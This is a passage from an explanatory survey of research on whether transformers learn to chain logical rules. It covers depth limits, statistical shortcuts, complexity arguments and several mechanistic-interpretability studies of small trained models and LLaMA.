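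More complicated machines generally needed more layers, but solvable machines did not always need fewer than non-solvable ones. One non-solvable task is tracking five objects under even rearrangements, which consist of an even number of swaps. The best model reached 100% on this task with seven layers. The same task with four objects is solvable and forms part of the five-object task, but the models needed ten layers to exceed 99%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger task may be easier to learn because each correct answer carries more information. The experiment also couldn't distinguish fixed from logarithmic depth, since composing 100 symbols in pairs takes only seven levels.

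Liu and colleagues looked at attention patterns in some of the successful models. In a four-layer model trained on the walker, heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over the earlier moves, as heads summing those moves would. Some heads in the last layer focused on the latest visit to a wall and ignored everything before it. Both patterns match the two-layer solution, but the researchers call this analysis preliminary and do not claim that the models implement the constructions from their proofs.

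### Rare counts and longer strings

The parity models described earlier, which lost accuracy when the share of 1s moved away from half, had trained on strings of 40 symbols. Liu and colleagues tested them on strings of the same length in which 1s made up 5% to 95% of the symbols. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, and it made no mistakes at any share of 1s.

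A model that counts 1s is trained on almost no strings with unusual totals. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a string of 40 symbols contains 20 1s on average, and the chance of five or fewer is below one in a million. Liu and colleagues grouped test strings by their number of 1s and found lower accuracy for counts that were rarer in training.

The models made more errors at low counts than at high ones, even though every training string passes through low counts near its beginning. They had apparently linked the count to the position, so a count of three was familiar at the sixth symbol but not at the fortieth. Shifting all the positions by a random amount during training considerably improved accuracy at low counts.

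Liu and colleagues conclude that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". In the parity task, the count of 1s determines the answer exactly, unlike the number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem, but a model that relies on this count must have seen each possible value often enough. A step-by-step procedure for parity only has to handle two states, both of which are common.

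A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar problems could therefore occur because the model used a cue that was never reliable or because it only partly learned a valid method. The distribution of errors can help distinguish the two. If the model partly learned a valid method, errors should cluster where some intermediate quantity takes values that were rare in training, as they did for parity.

Models trained on strings of 40 symbols also lost accuracy sharply on longer ones, on parity and on matching nested brackets, while the LSTM again made no errors. Random shifts and removing position information both helped here too, but neither gave perfect results.

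Liu and colleagues found a fix that combines two changes. First, the model writes down the state after every symbol and reads it back before handling the next one. Second, a recency bias makes attention favour nearby tokens. Writing down the states did not by itself improve accuracy on longer strings, because the model could still count over the whole string instead of using them. With the recency bias, the latest state and the current symbol are easiest to use, and a step-by-step procedure needs nothing else. Models trained this way kept their accuracy on strings with other proportions of 1s and on longer strings. However, they are slower because they again take one step for each symbol.

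*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to track states when it writes them down. How far this works beyond the training length depends on the task's algebraic structure.

### Which shortcut do models learn?

Liu and colleagues showed that models find shortcuts, but not which ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* by training GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes to track the order of three or five objects through strings of 100 rearrangements. They then worked out what each possible method should look like inside the network.

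A probe can distinguish some of the methods. Layer 5 should contain the correct order for only about the first five positions if the model works step by step, but for the first 32 if it composes in pairs. With a fixed-depth method, the order should become readable at every position after the same few layers. In the trained models, the number of positions with a readable order grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if they compose in pairs.

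To check that the models also used this information, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a string, which changed the final order. At one layer, they then replaced the internal activity for the beginning of the string with activity from the original version and checked whether the original answer came back. At deeper layers, they had to restore a longer stretch, because the effect of the first rearrangement had already moved to later positions. The length of that stretch again grew roughly exponentially with depth.

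About half of the GPT-2 models used a more complicated method. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used composition in pairs to choose among the rest. So one model can combine a simple count with a structured procedure. Even the order of the training examples could determine which method a model learned. The models that used the count generally did worse on longer strings, though they still got the odd-or-even part right at lengths where they no longer got the full order right.

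Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step tracking. They also found no sign of a pure fixed-depth solution, even for three objects, where one exists. They caution that their tests can rule out a method but can't prove that a model uses it. In the models that relied on composition alone, attention in the later layers formed the tree-like pattern that repeated pairing would produce.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the same idea from the outside, by measuring how the manageable length depends on the size of the model. They trained transformers on even rearrangements of five objects, with 100 million strings of up to 1,024 symbols. For each number of layers d, they recorded the greatest length n at which the best model was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit

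```
d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8
```

quite closely. Each doubling of the length costs about five extra layers, so according to the formula, 24 layers are enough for about 310 symbols. Step-by-step tracking with one layer per symbol would reach 24. Making the network wider was a poor substitute for depth, as doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven symbols.

Later experiments confirm that these solutions are fragile. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts a string as correct only if every state is right. Transformers trained on short strings of rearrangements of five objects got at most 68.2% of 40-symbol strings right, and none got any string of 100 or more symbols right. The best result came from a network that repeated its layers once per symbol, while those with two or six separate layers stayed below 15%.

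*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tests a transformer with added recurrence on simple swaps of five objects. After 256 swaps, one version gave the correct final order 97.3% of the time. A standard transformer was correct 0.85% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible orders. When arbitrary rearrangements replaced the swaps, all the models scored close to chance at that length.

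### Chains of single-condition rules

Rules with one condition are easy to compose in the same way. If each atom is a point and each rule "if A then B" is an arrow from A to B, a query is provable when a path of arrows leads to it from a fact. Suppose eight rules lead from A through B, C and so on to I. After one round of joining neighbouring arrows, the network has a direct connection from A to C. After two rounds it has one from A to E, and after three, one from A to I.

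Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can do this for any graph. The network keeps a table that records, for every pair of points, whether a path of limited length connects them. Write Bₖ(i, j) for "a path of at most 2ᵏ arrows leads from i to j". The update rule is

```
Bₖ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some point m, Bₖ(i, m) and Bₖ(m, j) are both true
```

Each round takes two layers and doubles the length of the paths in the table. Preparation and reading off the answer take another 18 layers, so a 32-layer model can handle any graph with up to 128 points, and an 80-layer model can handle about two billion. However, the method needs an extra token for every combination of i, m and j, which comes to 27,000 tokens for a problem with 30 atoms.

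*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a related construction in which each additional layer doubles the length of the paths. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) shows that a model can sometimes cover more steps than doubling would give if the statements come in a favourable order.

Trained models can learn to join paths too. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find the next step on a path from a start to a goal. This task is equivalent to finding a proof with single-condition rules. In one example, Alice is a mammal, mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. To prove that Alice can shiver, the model has to choose "Alice is warm-blooded" as the next step rather than "Alice has fur", which doesn't lead to that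 conclusion.

The training graphs strongly affected what the models learned. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a six-layer model trained on them failed when it had to look further ahead. Saparov and colleagues then designed graphs in which simple heuristics don't help and all distances are equally common. A model trained on these was almost perfect on all three types of test graph, which had up to 41 points.

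They also traced which attention operations affected the model's answers. Each point appeared to store either the set of points it could reach or the set of points that could reach it, and each layer merged these sets to cover longer paths. This is the joining procedure described above, applied to all points at once.

The task became harder for the models to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the models write out intermediate steps made it easier, but larger graphs were still difficult. A model trained on distances up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 but not beyond. So with doubling, a few layers can be enough for a long chain, but training does not guarantee that the network will learn to use them this way.

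### Rules with several conditions

Most SimpleLogic problems also contain rules with two or three conditions, and merging these requires a much larger table. Two single-condition rules always merge into another single-condition rule, so a table with one entry for each pair of atoms can hold every result. For 30 atoms, that is 900 entries. But merging "if E and F then B" and "if G and H then C" into "if B and C then D" gives "if E, F, G and H then D", which has four conditions, and further merging can add more. A table for such rules needs an entry for every possible set of conditions, and 30 atoms have about a billion sets.

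The number of merged rules can also grow quickly. If four different rules conclude each condition of a three-condition rule, there are 4³ = 64 ways to merge them in a single round. Forward chaining avoids this growth because it records only which atoms it has proved, but each round must finish before the next can start.

Liu and colleagues' construction for semiautomata has the same problem. Forward chaining is a semiautomaton if each state is a set of proved atoms, and composing its rounds in pairs would reduce eight rounds to three levels. With 30 atoms, however, there are 2³⁰ possible states, so the construction's feed-forward part would need a width of about 10¹⁸.

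A cleverer method might avoid these requirements, but complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that one works in all cases. Deciding whether a set of Horn clauses is satisfiable is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as some power of the input length, and P-complete problems are the hardest in that class to speed up by working in parallel. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) connects this result to rule-chaining. Horn clauses include definite clauses and rules that end in a contradiction. If an ordinary atom, "false", stands for the contradiction, the clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when rule-chaining proves "false". Proving queries from definite clauses is therefore P-complete too. *When do modal definability and preservation theorems transfer to the finite?* (2026) relies on the same fact about Horn clauses.

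Rules with two conditions are already enough for this, so the important difference is between one condition and two. Longer rules can be split into two-condition rules. For example, "if A and B and C then D" is equivalent to "if A and B then X" together with "if X and C then D", where X is a new atom.

Merrill and Sabharwal state that unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few researchers believe, no transformer whose depth grows as the logarithm of the input length, or as any fixed power of that logarithm, can solve all problems with Horn clauses. Chains of rules with several conditions therefore almost certainly have no general shallow solution, unlike long chains of single-condition rules.

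This limit concerns the hardest problems as they grow without bound, so shortcuts may still solve many smaller ones. If B is a fact, for instance, "if B and C then D" works like the single-condition rule "if C then D". A network could remove all conditions that are facts in one layer, then join the remaining single-condition rules by doubling. It would handle some long chains in very few layers but fail on proofs in which a rule has two conditions that still need proving. Because its accuracy would depend on the shape of the proof as well as its depth, it could do well on problems from one sampler but badly on those from another, much as a parity model fails on counts it hasn't seen.

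When rules have several conditions, the available evidence does not suggest that models compress the steps much. Vompa and Tammet found that training on derivations gave its full benefit to a model's direct answers only if the model had at least as many layers as the problem had rounds of forward chaining. As described earlier, direct answers needed many more layers than that to match written reasoning.

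They also tried a network that applies one layer eight times instead of using eight different layers. This suits forward chaining, which repeats the same operation every round. With a larger feed-forward part, the network was 6.8 points more accurate on LP than the standard network of the same kind. Without the larger feed-forward part, the difference was only 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

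## Do some trained models chain rules after all?

Some trained transformers do chain rules, at least on problems simpler than SimpleLogic's. Researchers have traced the procedure through the layers of several small models. In the best cases, they also changed a value inside the network and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough of these tests. Each problem is a tree of 16 numbered points, each with at most two children. The input lists the 15 parent-child connections in random order, then a goal (a point without children) and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal. As in the graphs described earlier, each connection acts as a one-condition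 rule, so this path is a proof of the goal.

Suppose part of a tree looks like this, with 4 as the root and 9 as the goal:

```
4 → 8 → 2 → 5 → 9
4 → 13
8 → 11
```

The root has two children, 8 and 13, and neither number by itself indicates which one leads to 9. To choose 8 as the first step, the model has to work back from 9 before it writes anything.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer on 150,000 trees. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. They found that it works as follows:

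1. The first layer copies each parent onto the token of its child, so that this token holds the whole connection. It also copies the goal, 9, onto the last token of the input.
2. The second layer finds the connection whose child is 9 and copies the parent, 5, onto the last token.
3. The third layer does the same for 5 and copies 2. The fourth copies 8, and the fifth copies 4, which is the root.

This is backward chaining, with one rule per layer. The first layer only gathers connections, so a six-layer model can climb five levels.

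For the gathering step, the evidence comes from probes. Before the first layer, a probe could hardly read a connection from the child's token (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). After the first layer, its score was 1.00. A probe shows only that information is present, so for the climbing steps the team used a stricter test called causal scrubbing. If the hypothesis is right, the head in layer 3 outputs whichever point is two levels above the goal, and nothing else about the tree matters. Replacing this output with the one from a different tree that has the same point in that place should then do no harm. They measured the result as

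```
(loss after replacement − loss of random guessing)
/ (normal loss − loss of random guessing)
```

which is 100% if the replacement makes no difference and 0% if the model is reduced to guessing. For goals up to five steps away, the score was close to 100%.

On longer paths, the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but replacing the outputs of the last two layers made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Those two layers must do something else when the goal is far away.

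### What the model does when it runs out of layers

A path in a 16-point tree can have up to 15 steps. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other points in parallel. It stores the results on tokens it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. These climbs begin without any information about the goal, because the goal comes after the connections in the input and each token can use only earlier ones. The climb at one position, for example, started from point 6 in most trees. If the climb from the goal reaches point B, and a register token holds the path from B further up, the last layers can join the two paths.

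To test this, the team replaced the contents of the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. The model therefore depends on the stored paths when climbing from the goal is not enough, but it also makes an informed guess.

The guess favours children of the current point that have children of their own. In the last two layers, each connection lowers its child's score and raises its parent's, except for connections leading out of the current point, which do neither. Most points in the middle of the tree are both a child and a parent, so the two effects roughly cancel. A child of the current point avoids the reduction, and its score rises if it has children. The guess works quite well on long paths, which have fewer branches in these data. Brinkmann and colleagues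 based this part of their account on probes and the model's weights and did not test it with an intervention, so it is less certain than the rest.

The tree model reached 99.7% accuracy by combining exact chaining, a parallel shortcut and a statistical one. The RP-trained BERT's results on SimpleLogic suggested a similar mixture, reliable for the first few steps and increasingly dependent on guesses after that. The tree model shows that ordinary training can produce such a combination, but it doesn't prove that BERT works this way.

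There are two reasons for caution about the tree results. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on shuffled connections but analysed in detail only inputs that list them from the bottom of the tree upwards, though they saw similar mechanisms, with different register tokens, in other orders. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, also found a flaw in the dataset. The program that generated the trees built the correct path first and then attached the remaining points in numerical order, so any parent off the correct path always had a lower number than its children. Maltoni and Ferrara removed this regularity and trained a new model, which wrote 99.9% of paths without any error. They report that the earlier findings held for this model.

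### Horizontal and vertical reasoning

Maltoni and Ferrara distinguish two ways a model can chain rules. In horizontal reasoning, the model writes an intermediate conclusion and uses it to derive the next, so the chain runs along the text. In vertical reasoning, the model works through the chain from layer to layer before it outputs the first word. The tree model has to reason vertically because its first step depends on the whole path.

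To study the horizontal kind, they gave a much smaller model five one-condition rules in random order and asked whether another rule follows from them. For example:

```
Rules:   C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E
Query:   A>F
Output:  A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F, yes
```

The model had two layers, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward part. It learned the task from 3,072 examples and made practically no errors on 1,024 new ones, but only about a fifth of training runs reached this accuracy within 250 passes through the data.

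The model chains rules mainly through two kinds of attention link, both of which rely on copying in the first layer. In each given rule, the first layer copies the condition onto the conclusion, so the token B in "A>B" also carries A. In the output, it copies each letter onto the symbol that follows.

- **Completing a rule.** After the model has written "A>", the symbol ">" carries A. The second layer finds the given conclusion that also carries A and copies it, so the model writes B.
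- **Joining two rules.** After "A>B," the comma carries B. The second layer finds the given rule that has B as its condition, and the model starts the next rule with B.

Finally, the last output position compares the query's conclusion, F, with the conclusions written so far. If F is among them, the answer is yes.

Over 4,096 new problems, an average of 99.2% of the attention went to the expected token when completing a rule, and 99.8% when joining two rules. Maltoni and Ferrara observed these patterns but did not intervene on them. Attention weights can mislead in a large network, where information has many other routes. This model has one head per layer and no other way to move information between tokens, so the patterns are stronger evidence than usual.

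The order in which the model learned its task also fits this account. At one point in one training run, the model wrote every chain correctly but got only 54.7% of the final answers right, so it had learned to chain before it learned to compare the result with the query.

### Removing the written chain

In the same study, Maltoni and Ferrara trained a larger model, with six layers and eight heads per layer, on the five-rule task using only yes-or-no answers. Even with up to 150,000 examples, it memorised the training set almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on new problems. Six layers are enough to follow five rules vertically, so the architecture did not cause the failure.

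In an earlier version of the data, a small two-layer model succeeded with yes-or-no training by learning to count the different letters in each problem, because problems with a broken chain always contained one more. In the tree data, the numbering similarly contained clues to the answer. When asked only whether the goal was reachable, the model scored 80% to 90% on the flawed data but only 50% to 60% once those clues were removed.

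These comparisons keep the type of problem the same and change mainly the output, so they are good evidence that the output format matters. The direction of the output matters too. The two-layer model got 99.7% of tree paths right after two passes through the data when it wrote them from the goal up, but only 54% after 50 passes when it wrote them from the root down. Each point has one parent, so each written step upward requires a single lookup. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can trace such a path if it writes one point at a time.

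It is less obvious why writing the path from the root down should help a six-layer model, since the hardest step comes first. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that this order lets the model learn easy cases first and build on them to solve harder ones. The last points on the path are close to the goal and easy to predict, and the model did learn these first, along with the shortest paths. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the easy cases.

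### Chaining without written steps

Models do not always need to write out the steps. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on chains of small sums, such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d", and asked only for the value of the last variable. The premises always appeared in the order they were needed. After training on problems with one to five steps, the model was 99% accurate on six steps and almost 90% on seven.

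Their interventions give direct evidence that the model used intermediate results. They changed the numbers in the first two steps and copied the resulting internal activity into a run on the original problem, a technique called activation patching. Patching also had a strong effect at later steps when the change altered the result of step 2, but the effect faded after step 2 when the result stayed the same. The later steps evidently depended on that result rather than on the numbers used to compute it.

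The chaining disappeared when Lin and colleagues shuffled the premises in training. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, and the errors revealed a shortcut. In "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", a model can add up 6, 2, −3 and 4 without computing a or b. This shortcut fails for "b=3−a", where the minus sign applies to every number that makes up a. When tested with premises in order, the model trained on shuffled premises solved 92% of five-step problems in which no variable was subtracted, 20% with one such subtraction and 4% with two.

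SimpleLogic also gives its rules in no useful order, which might be one reason models trained on it don't chain reliably. But Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled their connections too, and their model still learned to chain, so shuffling alone doesn't explain the failure.

### Finding the right rule and facts

Problems with more complicated rules are closer to SimpleLogic. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied problems that contain two separate chains, such as:

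```
Rules:  if K then D; if V then E; if D or E then A;
        if P then T; if T then S
Facts:  K is true. V is false. P is true.
Query:  A
```

The rule "if D or E then A" is equivalent to two rules with one condition each. Other problems replace "or" with "and", which makes it an ordinary rule with two conditions. The model has to write a short proof, which here begins with "K is true". Hong and colleagues focused on how the model chooses this first atom, because the choice requires finding the right chain, following it back to its facts and checking which of those facts matter.

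A transformer with three layers and three heads per layer, trained on two million such problems, reached 100% accuracy. Its second layer produces a signal indicating which chain the query belongs to. If the query is about the simple chain (S in the example), the second layer has already found the starting atom, P, and the third layer passes it on. If the query is A, the first two layers supply a partial answer by favouring true atoms if the rule contains "or" and false ones if it contains "and". The third layer then picks out the atom that belongs to the right chain.

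Two interventions support this account:

- Subtracting the signal for the simple chain made the model start its proof with the correct atom of the other chain. Adding the signal had only half of the expected effect. The third layer directed more than 95% of its attention to the query token, as it does for the simple chain, but in more than 90% of cases the model didn't name that chain's first atom.
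- Replacing the second layer's activity at the answer position with that from a problem with "and" and "or" exchanged reduced accuracy from 100% to 70.87%. If facts are true half of the time, exchanging the two words changes the correct first atom in only about half of the problems, so accuracy would have stayed near 50% even if the model had relied on this activity completely. It therefore seems to get some of the information elsewhere.

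The experiments don't show how the model gets from A through D to K, which is the part that would count as chaining. Hong and colleagues also say that their evidence doesn't fully confirm how the third layer matches atoms to the chain. Their results are weaker evidence for rule-chaining than those of the tree study.

They then examined three general-purpose models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, on a shorter version with one rule in each chain. The prompt included a few solved examples. In all three they found four groups of attention heads, which act in this order:

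1. Some heads find the rule that concludes the queried atom.
2. Others carry this information to the last token before the answer.
3. A third group attends to the relevant facts.
4. The last group selects the atom that begins the proof.

To test whether these heads were sufficient, the team ran Gemma-2-9B on one problem while holding all its other attention heads at the values they had for a different query. With only 13 heads working normally, the model kept 94% of its usual preference for the right atom over the other query's answer. In the same test, Mistral-7B kept 98%. Removing any one of the four groups from Gemma's 13 heads reduced the preference to 17% or less, and in three of the four cases the model preferred the wrong atom.

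The order of these steps resembles the start of backward chaining, since the model goes from the query to a rule and then to the facts. But one rule is enough to answer each query, so the models never have to derive a conclusion and use it in another rule. The two smaller models also made many mistakes even though they only had to handle "or". About 70% of Mistral-7B's proofs were correct, and 83% of Gemma-2-9B's.

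### A model that tries every possibility

Not every logic model that researchers have reverse-engineered chains rules. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT. Each problem has ten clauses, such as "x or not y", over at most five variables, and the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Chaining would solve these problems, because the clause "x or y" means both "if not x, then y" and "if not y, then x", and a problem has no solution exactly when such rules lead from some variable to its negation and back.

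The model reached 99.76% accuracy by another method. Its first layer gathers the two parts of each clause on one token. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward part react to whether particular assignments satisfy the clauses. If any one of them is strongly active, the model answers "satisfiable". Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can in effect check them all at once.

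This is a computational shortcut that gives the right answer for a legitimate reason, but without deriving one statement from another. It also depends on having few variables, since 30 variables would have about a billion assignments.

Palumbo and colleagues used this model to show how to test an explanation systematically. They write the explanation as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network, together with translations from the network's numbers into the program's symbols and back. The explanation then has to pass four tests, which they call axioms:

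1. Run the network and the program from the beginning up to some step. Their translated states should agree.
2. Give a single step of the program the network's actual state as its input. The result should agree with the network's next state.
3. Replace the network up to some step with the program. The network's final answer should stay the same.
4. Replace only a single part of the network with the corresponding step. The final answer should again stay the same.

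The first and third tests are necessary because errors can add up. An explanation with ten steps, each wrong 5% of the time, could be wrong on half of all problems.

The team compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one lists the assignments that activate each neuron, and the detailed one also allows for assignments that suppress it. The table gives upper estimates of how often each description failed.

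| Part of the network | Internal state differs | Final answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the clauses | below 0.01% | 4.2% |
| 34 neurons, simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| 34 neurons, detailed description | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple description gets the final answer right almost every time, yet in nearly a third of problems it is wrong about at least one neuron. An explanation can predict a model's answers very well while misdescribing how the model reaches them. The low figures in the last column also depend on setting active neurons to an artificially high value. Without this, replacing the neurons changed 13.5% of the answers under the simple description and 24.9% under the detailed one.

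### Why chaining appears here

The table compares these problems with SimpleLogic. It also includes the graph-search models of Saparov and colleagues, which merge sets of reachable points.

| Problems | Conditions per rule | Rules per conclusion | Output in training | Main procedure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees (Brinkmann and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | Whole path | Backward chaining, one level per layer |
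| Five rules (Maltoni and Ferrara) | 1 | 1 | Chain and answer | One lookup per written step |
| Graphs (Saparov and colleagues) | 1 | Often several | Next step | Merging of reachable sets |
| Two chains, three-layer model (Hong and colleagues) | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | Proof and answer | Partial answer, then refinement |
| SimpleLogic | 1 to 3 | Often several | True or false | Not known |

The clearest cases of chaining come from problems where each conclusion has one rule and each rule has one condition, so working backwards never involves a choice. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* makes a similar point about theoretical work on trees, where at most one path connects two points and a model hardly needs to search. If two rules concluded the same atom, a head like those in the tree model would find two matches and presumably copy a mixture of their conditions. If rules had several conditions,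 the head would also have to track several branches at once.

A model can learn a systematic procedure even when more than one rule leads to the same conclusion, as the models of Saparov and colleagues did. But those models were trained on 883 million examples from a generator designed to make simple heuristics useless, and every rule had only one condition.

Simple counts are also less useful for predicting the answer in these problems, because every tree has 15 connections and every problem of Maltoni and Ferrara has five rules. In SimpleLogic, the number of rules varies and predicts the answer. The letter count and the numbering of the trees show that other cues can easily be introduced by accident. These cues caused the most trouble when the model had to give only a yes-or-no answer, as in standard SimpleLogic training.

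None of these differences is a sufficient explanation. The WP-BART model of Enström and colleagues wrote whole proofs for SimpleLogic problems and still did badly on unfamiliar ones. The arithmetic model of Lin and colleagues chained steps without writing them down, though it had to produce one of 23 numbers, which gives more feedback than a yes or no. Even a closely related task can lead to a different method. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned representations instead of moving along the path layer by layer.

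Most of these mechanisms have also not been tested on problems from a different distribution, which is the test the SimpleLogic models failed. Brinkmann and colleagues, Maltoni and Ferrara, Palumbo and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues (for their three-layer model) all used new problems from the same generator as the training data. Lin and colleagues went somewhat further by testing accuracy on longer chains. The four axioms are defined relative to a particular distribution of inputs, so an explanation that satisfies them on one distribution could fail them on another.

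Saparov and colleagues went furthest, looking for the merging procedure in graphs from both their balanced generator and a simpler random one. It accounted for almost all of the trained models' answers. They did not find it in an untrained network, which they used as a control. They acknowledge that the models may also use other heuristics. A comparable test of the tree model would repeat the causal scrubbing on trees from a different generator, without retraining.

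## What did researchers find when they looked for proof trees in attention?

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis that if a model follows a proof, its attention should contain enough information to reconstruct the proof tree. This is looser than the specific hypothesis about each layer used to trace rule-chaining through small transformers, and it also suits larger models. Using a probe they built, called MechanisticProbe, they concluded that models often do reason step by step. But on logic problems their evidence comes from proofs with at most one rule, and the part of the tree that the probe recovered best coincides with a difference in wording.

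### From attention weights to a tree

Hou and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The other two, ProofWriter and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), used LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. ProofWriter contains English logic problems much like those of Clark and colleagues, along with their proofs. ARC contains multiple-choice questions from school science exams, about 1,000 of which have annotated reasoning steps.

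Each input is a set of statements, and the tree shows which statements are useful and how they build on one another. For the question whether Erin is white, a ProofWriter tree looks like this:

```
height 2    If someone is rough then they are white.
height 1    If someone is cold then they are rough.
height 0    Erin is cold.
```

In these proof trees, each rule is its own node, one level above whatever it uses. In the number task, the useful statements are the k smallest numbers, with the k-th smallest at the top and the others below it.

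For an input of 100 tokens, LLaMA has millions of attention weights, far too many for a simple probe. The team reduced them as follows:

1. They kept only the attention from the last token, where the model computes its answer. For LLaMA, they kept the attention from all the tokens of the question.
2. They averaged over all the heads in a layer.
3. For LLaMA, they averaged over the tokens of each statement, then took the largest value over the tokens of the question.
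4. For LLaMA, they left out layers whose attention they could remove with a loss of only about 2% in accuracy. On ProofWriter, this left 19 of the 32 layers for the version without extra training.

Each statement then has one number per layer, 12 for GPT-2 and up to 19 for LLaMA. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares these numbers with those of labelled statements and assigns the most common label among the closest matches. It first predicts whether a statement is useful, and then, given the statements that really are useful, predicts how high each one sits in the tree. The classifier has no parameters to train, which limits how much of the task it can learn by itself.

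To see how much the attention of a trained model adds, Hou and colleagues compared it with the attention of a randomly initialised copy:

```
score = (F1 of the model − F1 of the random model)
        / (1 − F1 of the random model)
```

They calculated F1 for each label and averaged the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. With 24 statements, the classifier's F1 for height was 90.51% using LLaMA's attention and 51.77% using the random model's. The score is (90.51 − 51.77) / (100 − 51.77), or 80.32%. A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random model's.

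### GPT-2 and the k-th smallest number

The team trained a separate GPT-2 for each k. The table gives scores in percent before and after this training. Before this training, GPT-2 never gave the right answer.

| k | Usefulness before | Height before | Usefulness after | Height after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.09 | – | 92.94 | – | 99.63 |
| 2 | 5.88 | 20.65 | 93.71 | 98.05 | 99.42 |
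| 4 | 20.73 | 8.04 | 88.34 | 92.52 | 94.89 |
| 6 | 24.82 | 11.18 | 86.89 | 95.06 | 92.62 |
| 8 | 22.30 | 1.06 | 78.73 | 93.93 | 91.29 |

After training, the probe recovered most of the tree. Its scores were also higher for models that had learned the task better. For k = 2, a GPT-2 with only its bias terms trained reached 76.84% accuracy and a height score of 68%, compared with 99.42% and 98% when all the parameters were trained. But before training, a model could have a usefulness score above 20% while never answering correctly.

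The lower and higher layers appeared to carry out different steps. In the lower layers, the last token attended to all of the k smallest numbers, and from about layer 10 it focused on the k-th smallest. The early attention is better evidence for a two-step method than the late focus, because it includes numbers the model never outputs, whereas any model that copies its answer from the list has to attend to the k-th smallest number at some point.

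With 64 numbers instead of 16, accuracy fell from nearly 100% at k = 1 to about 15% at k = 32. The usefulness score stayed above 30%, but the height score dropped to 0 at around k = 20. Hou and colleagues infer that the models perform two steps in sequence and that the second fails first. But the models still answered some questions correctly where the probe found no trace of the second step.

### LLaMA on logic and science questions

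The team tested two versions of LLaMA. The few-shot version saw four solved examples in its prompt, while the fine-tuned version had trained on ProofWriter and answered every test question correctly. These are the scores for problems of depth 1, in percent:

| Statements | Few-shot accuracy | Usefulness, few-shot | Height, few-shot | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
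| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 32.70 | 93.45 |
| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 15.84 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

The probe determined height well throughout, but it got worse at distinguishing useful statements from useless ones as the number of statements grew. With 24 statements, the few-shot usefulness score of 9.39% corresponds to an F1 of 53.25%. If two of the 24 statements are useful, labeling all of them useless gives an F1 of 47.8%. LLaMA's attention therefore barely indicated which premises mattered, although the model answered 86.13% of these problems correctly. The fine-tuned model answered every problem correctly, but its usefulness score was only 17.33%. Either it selects premises in a way that this simplified attention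 doesn't capture, or it doesn't select them at all.

At depth 0, where the model only has to find one matching fact, the fine-tuned version was more accurate than the few-shot version (100% against 81.72%) but had a lower usefulness score (49.08% against 57.21%).

The few-shot accuracy figures are also somewhat uncertain. An appendix gives 78.33% for the same prompt at depth 1, which is below every figure in the table, and Hou and colleagues do not explain the difference. With eight solved examples instead of four, accuracy at depth 1 dropped to 52.96%, close to chance.

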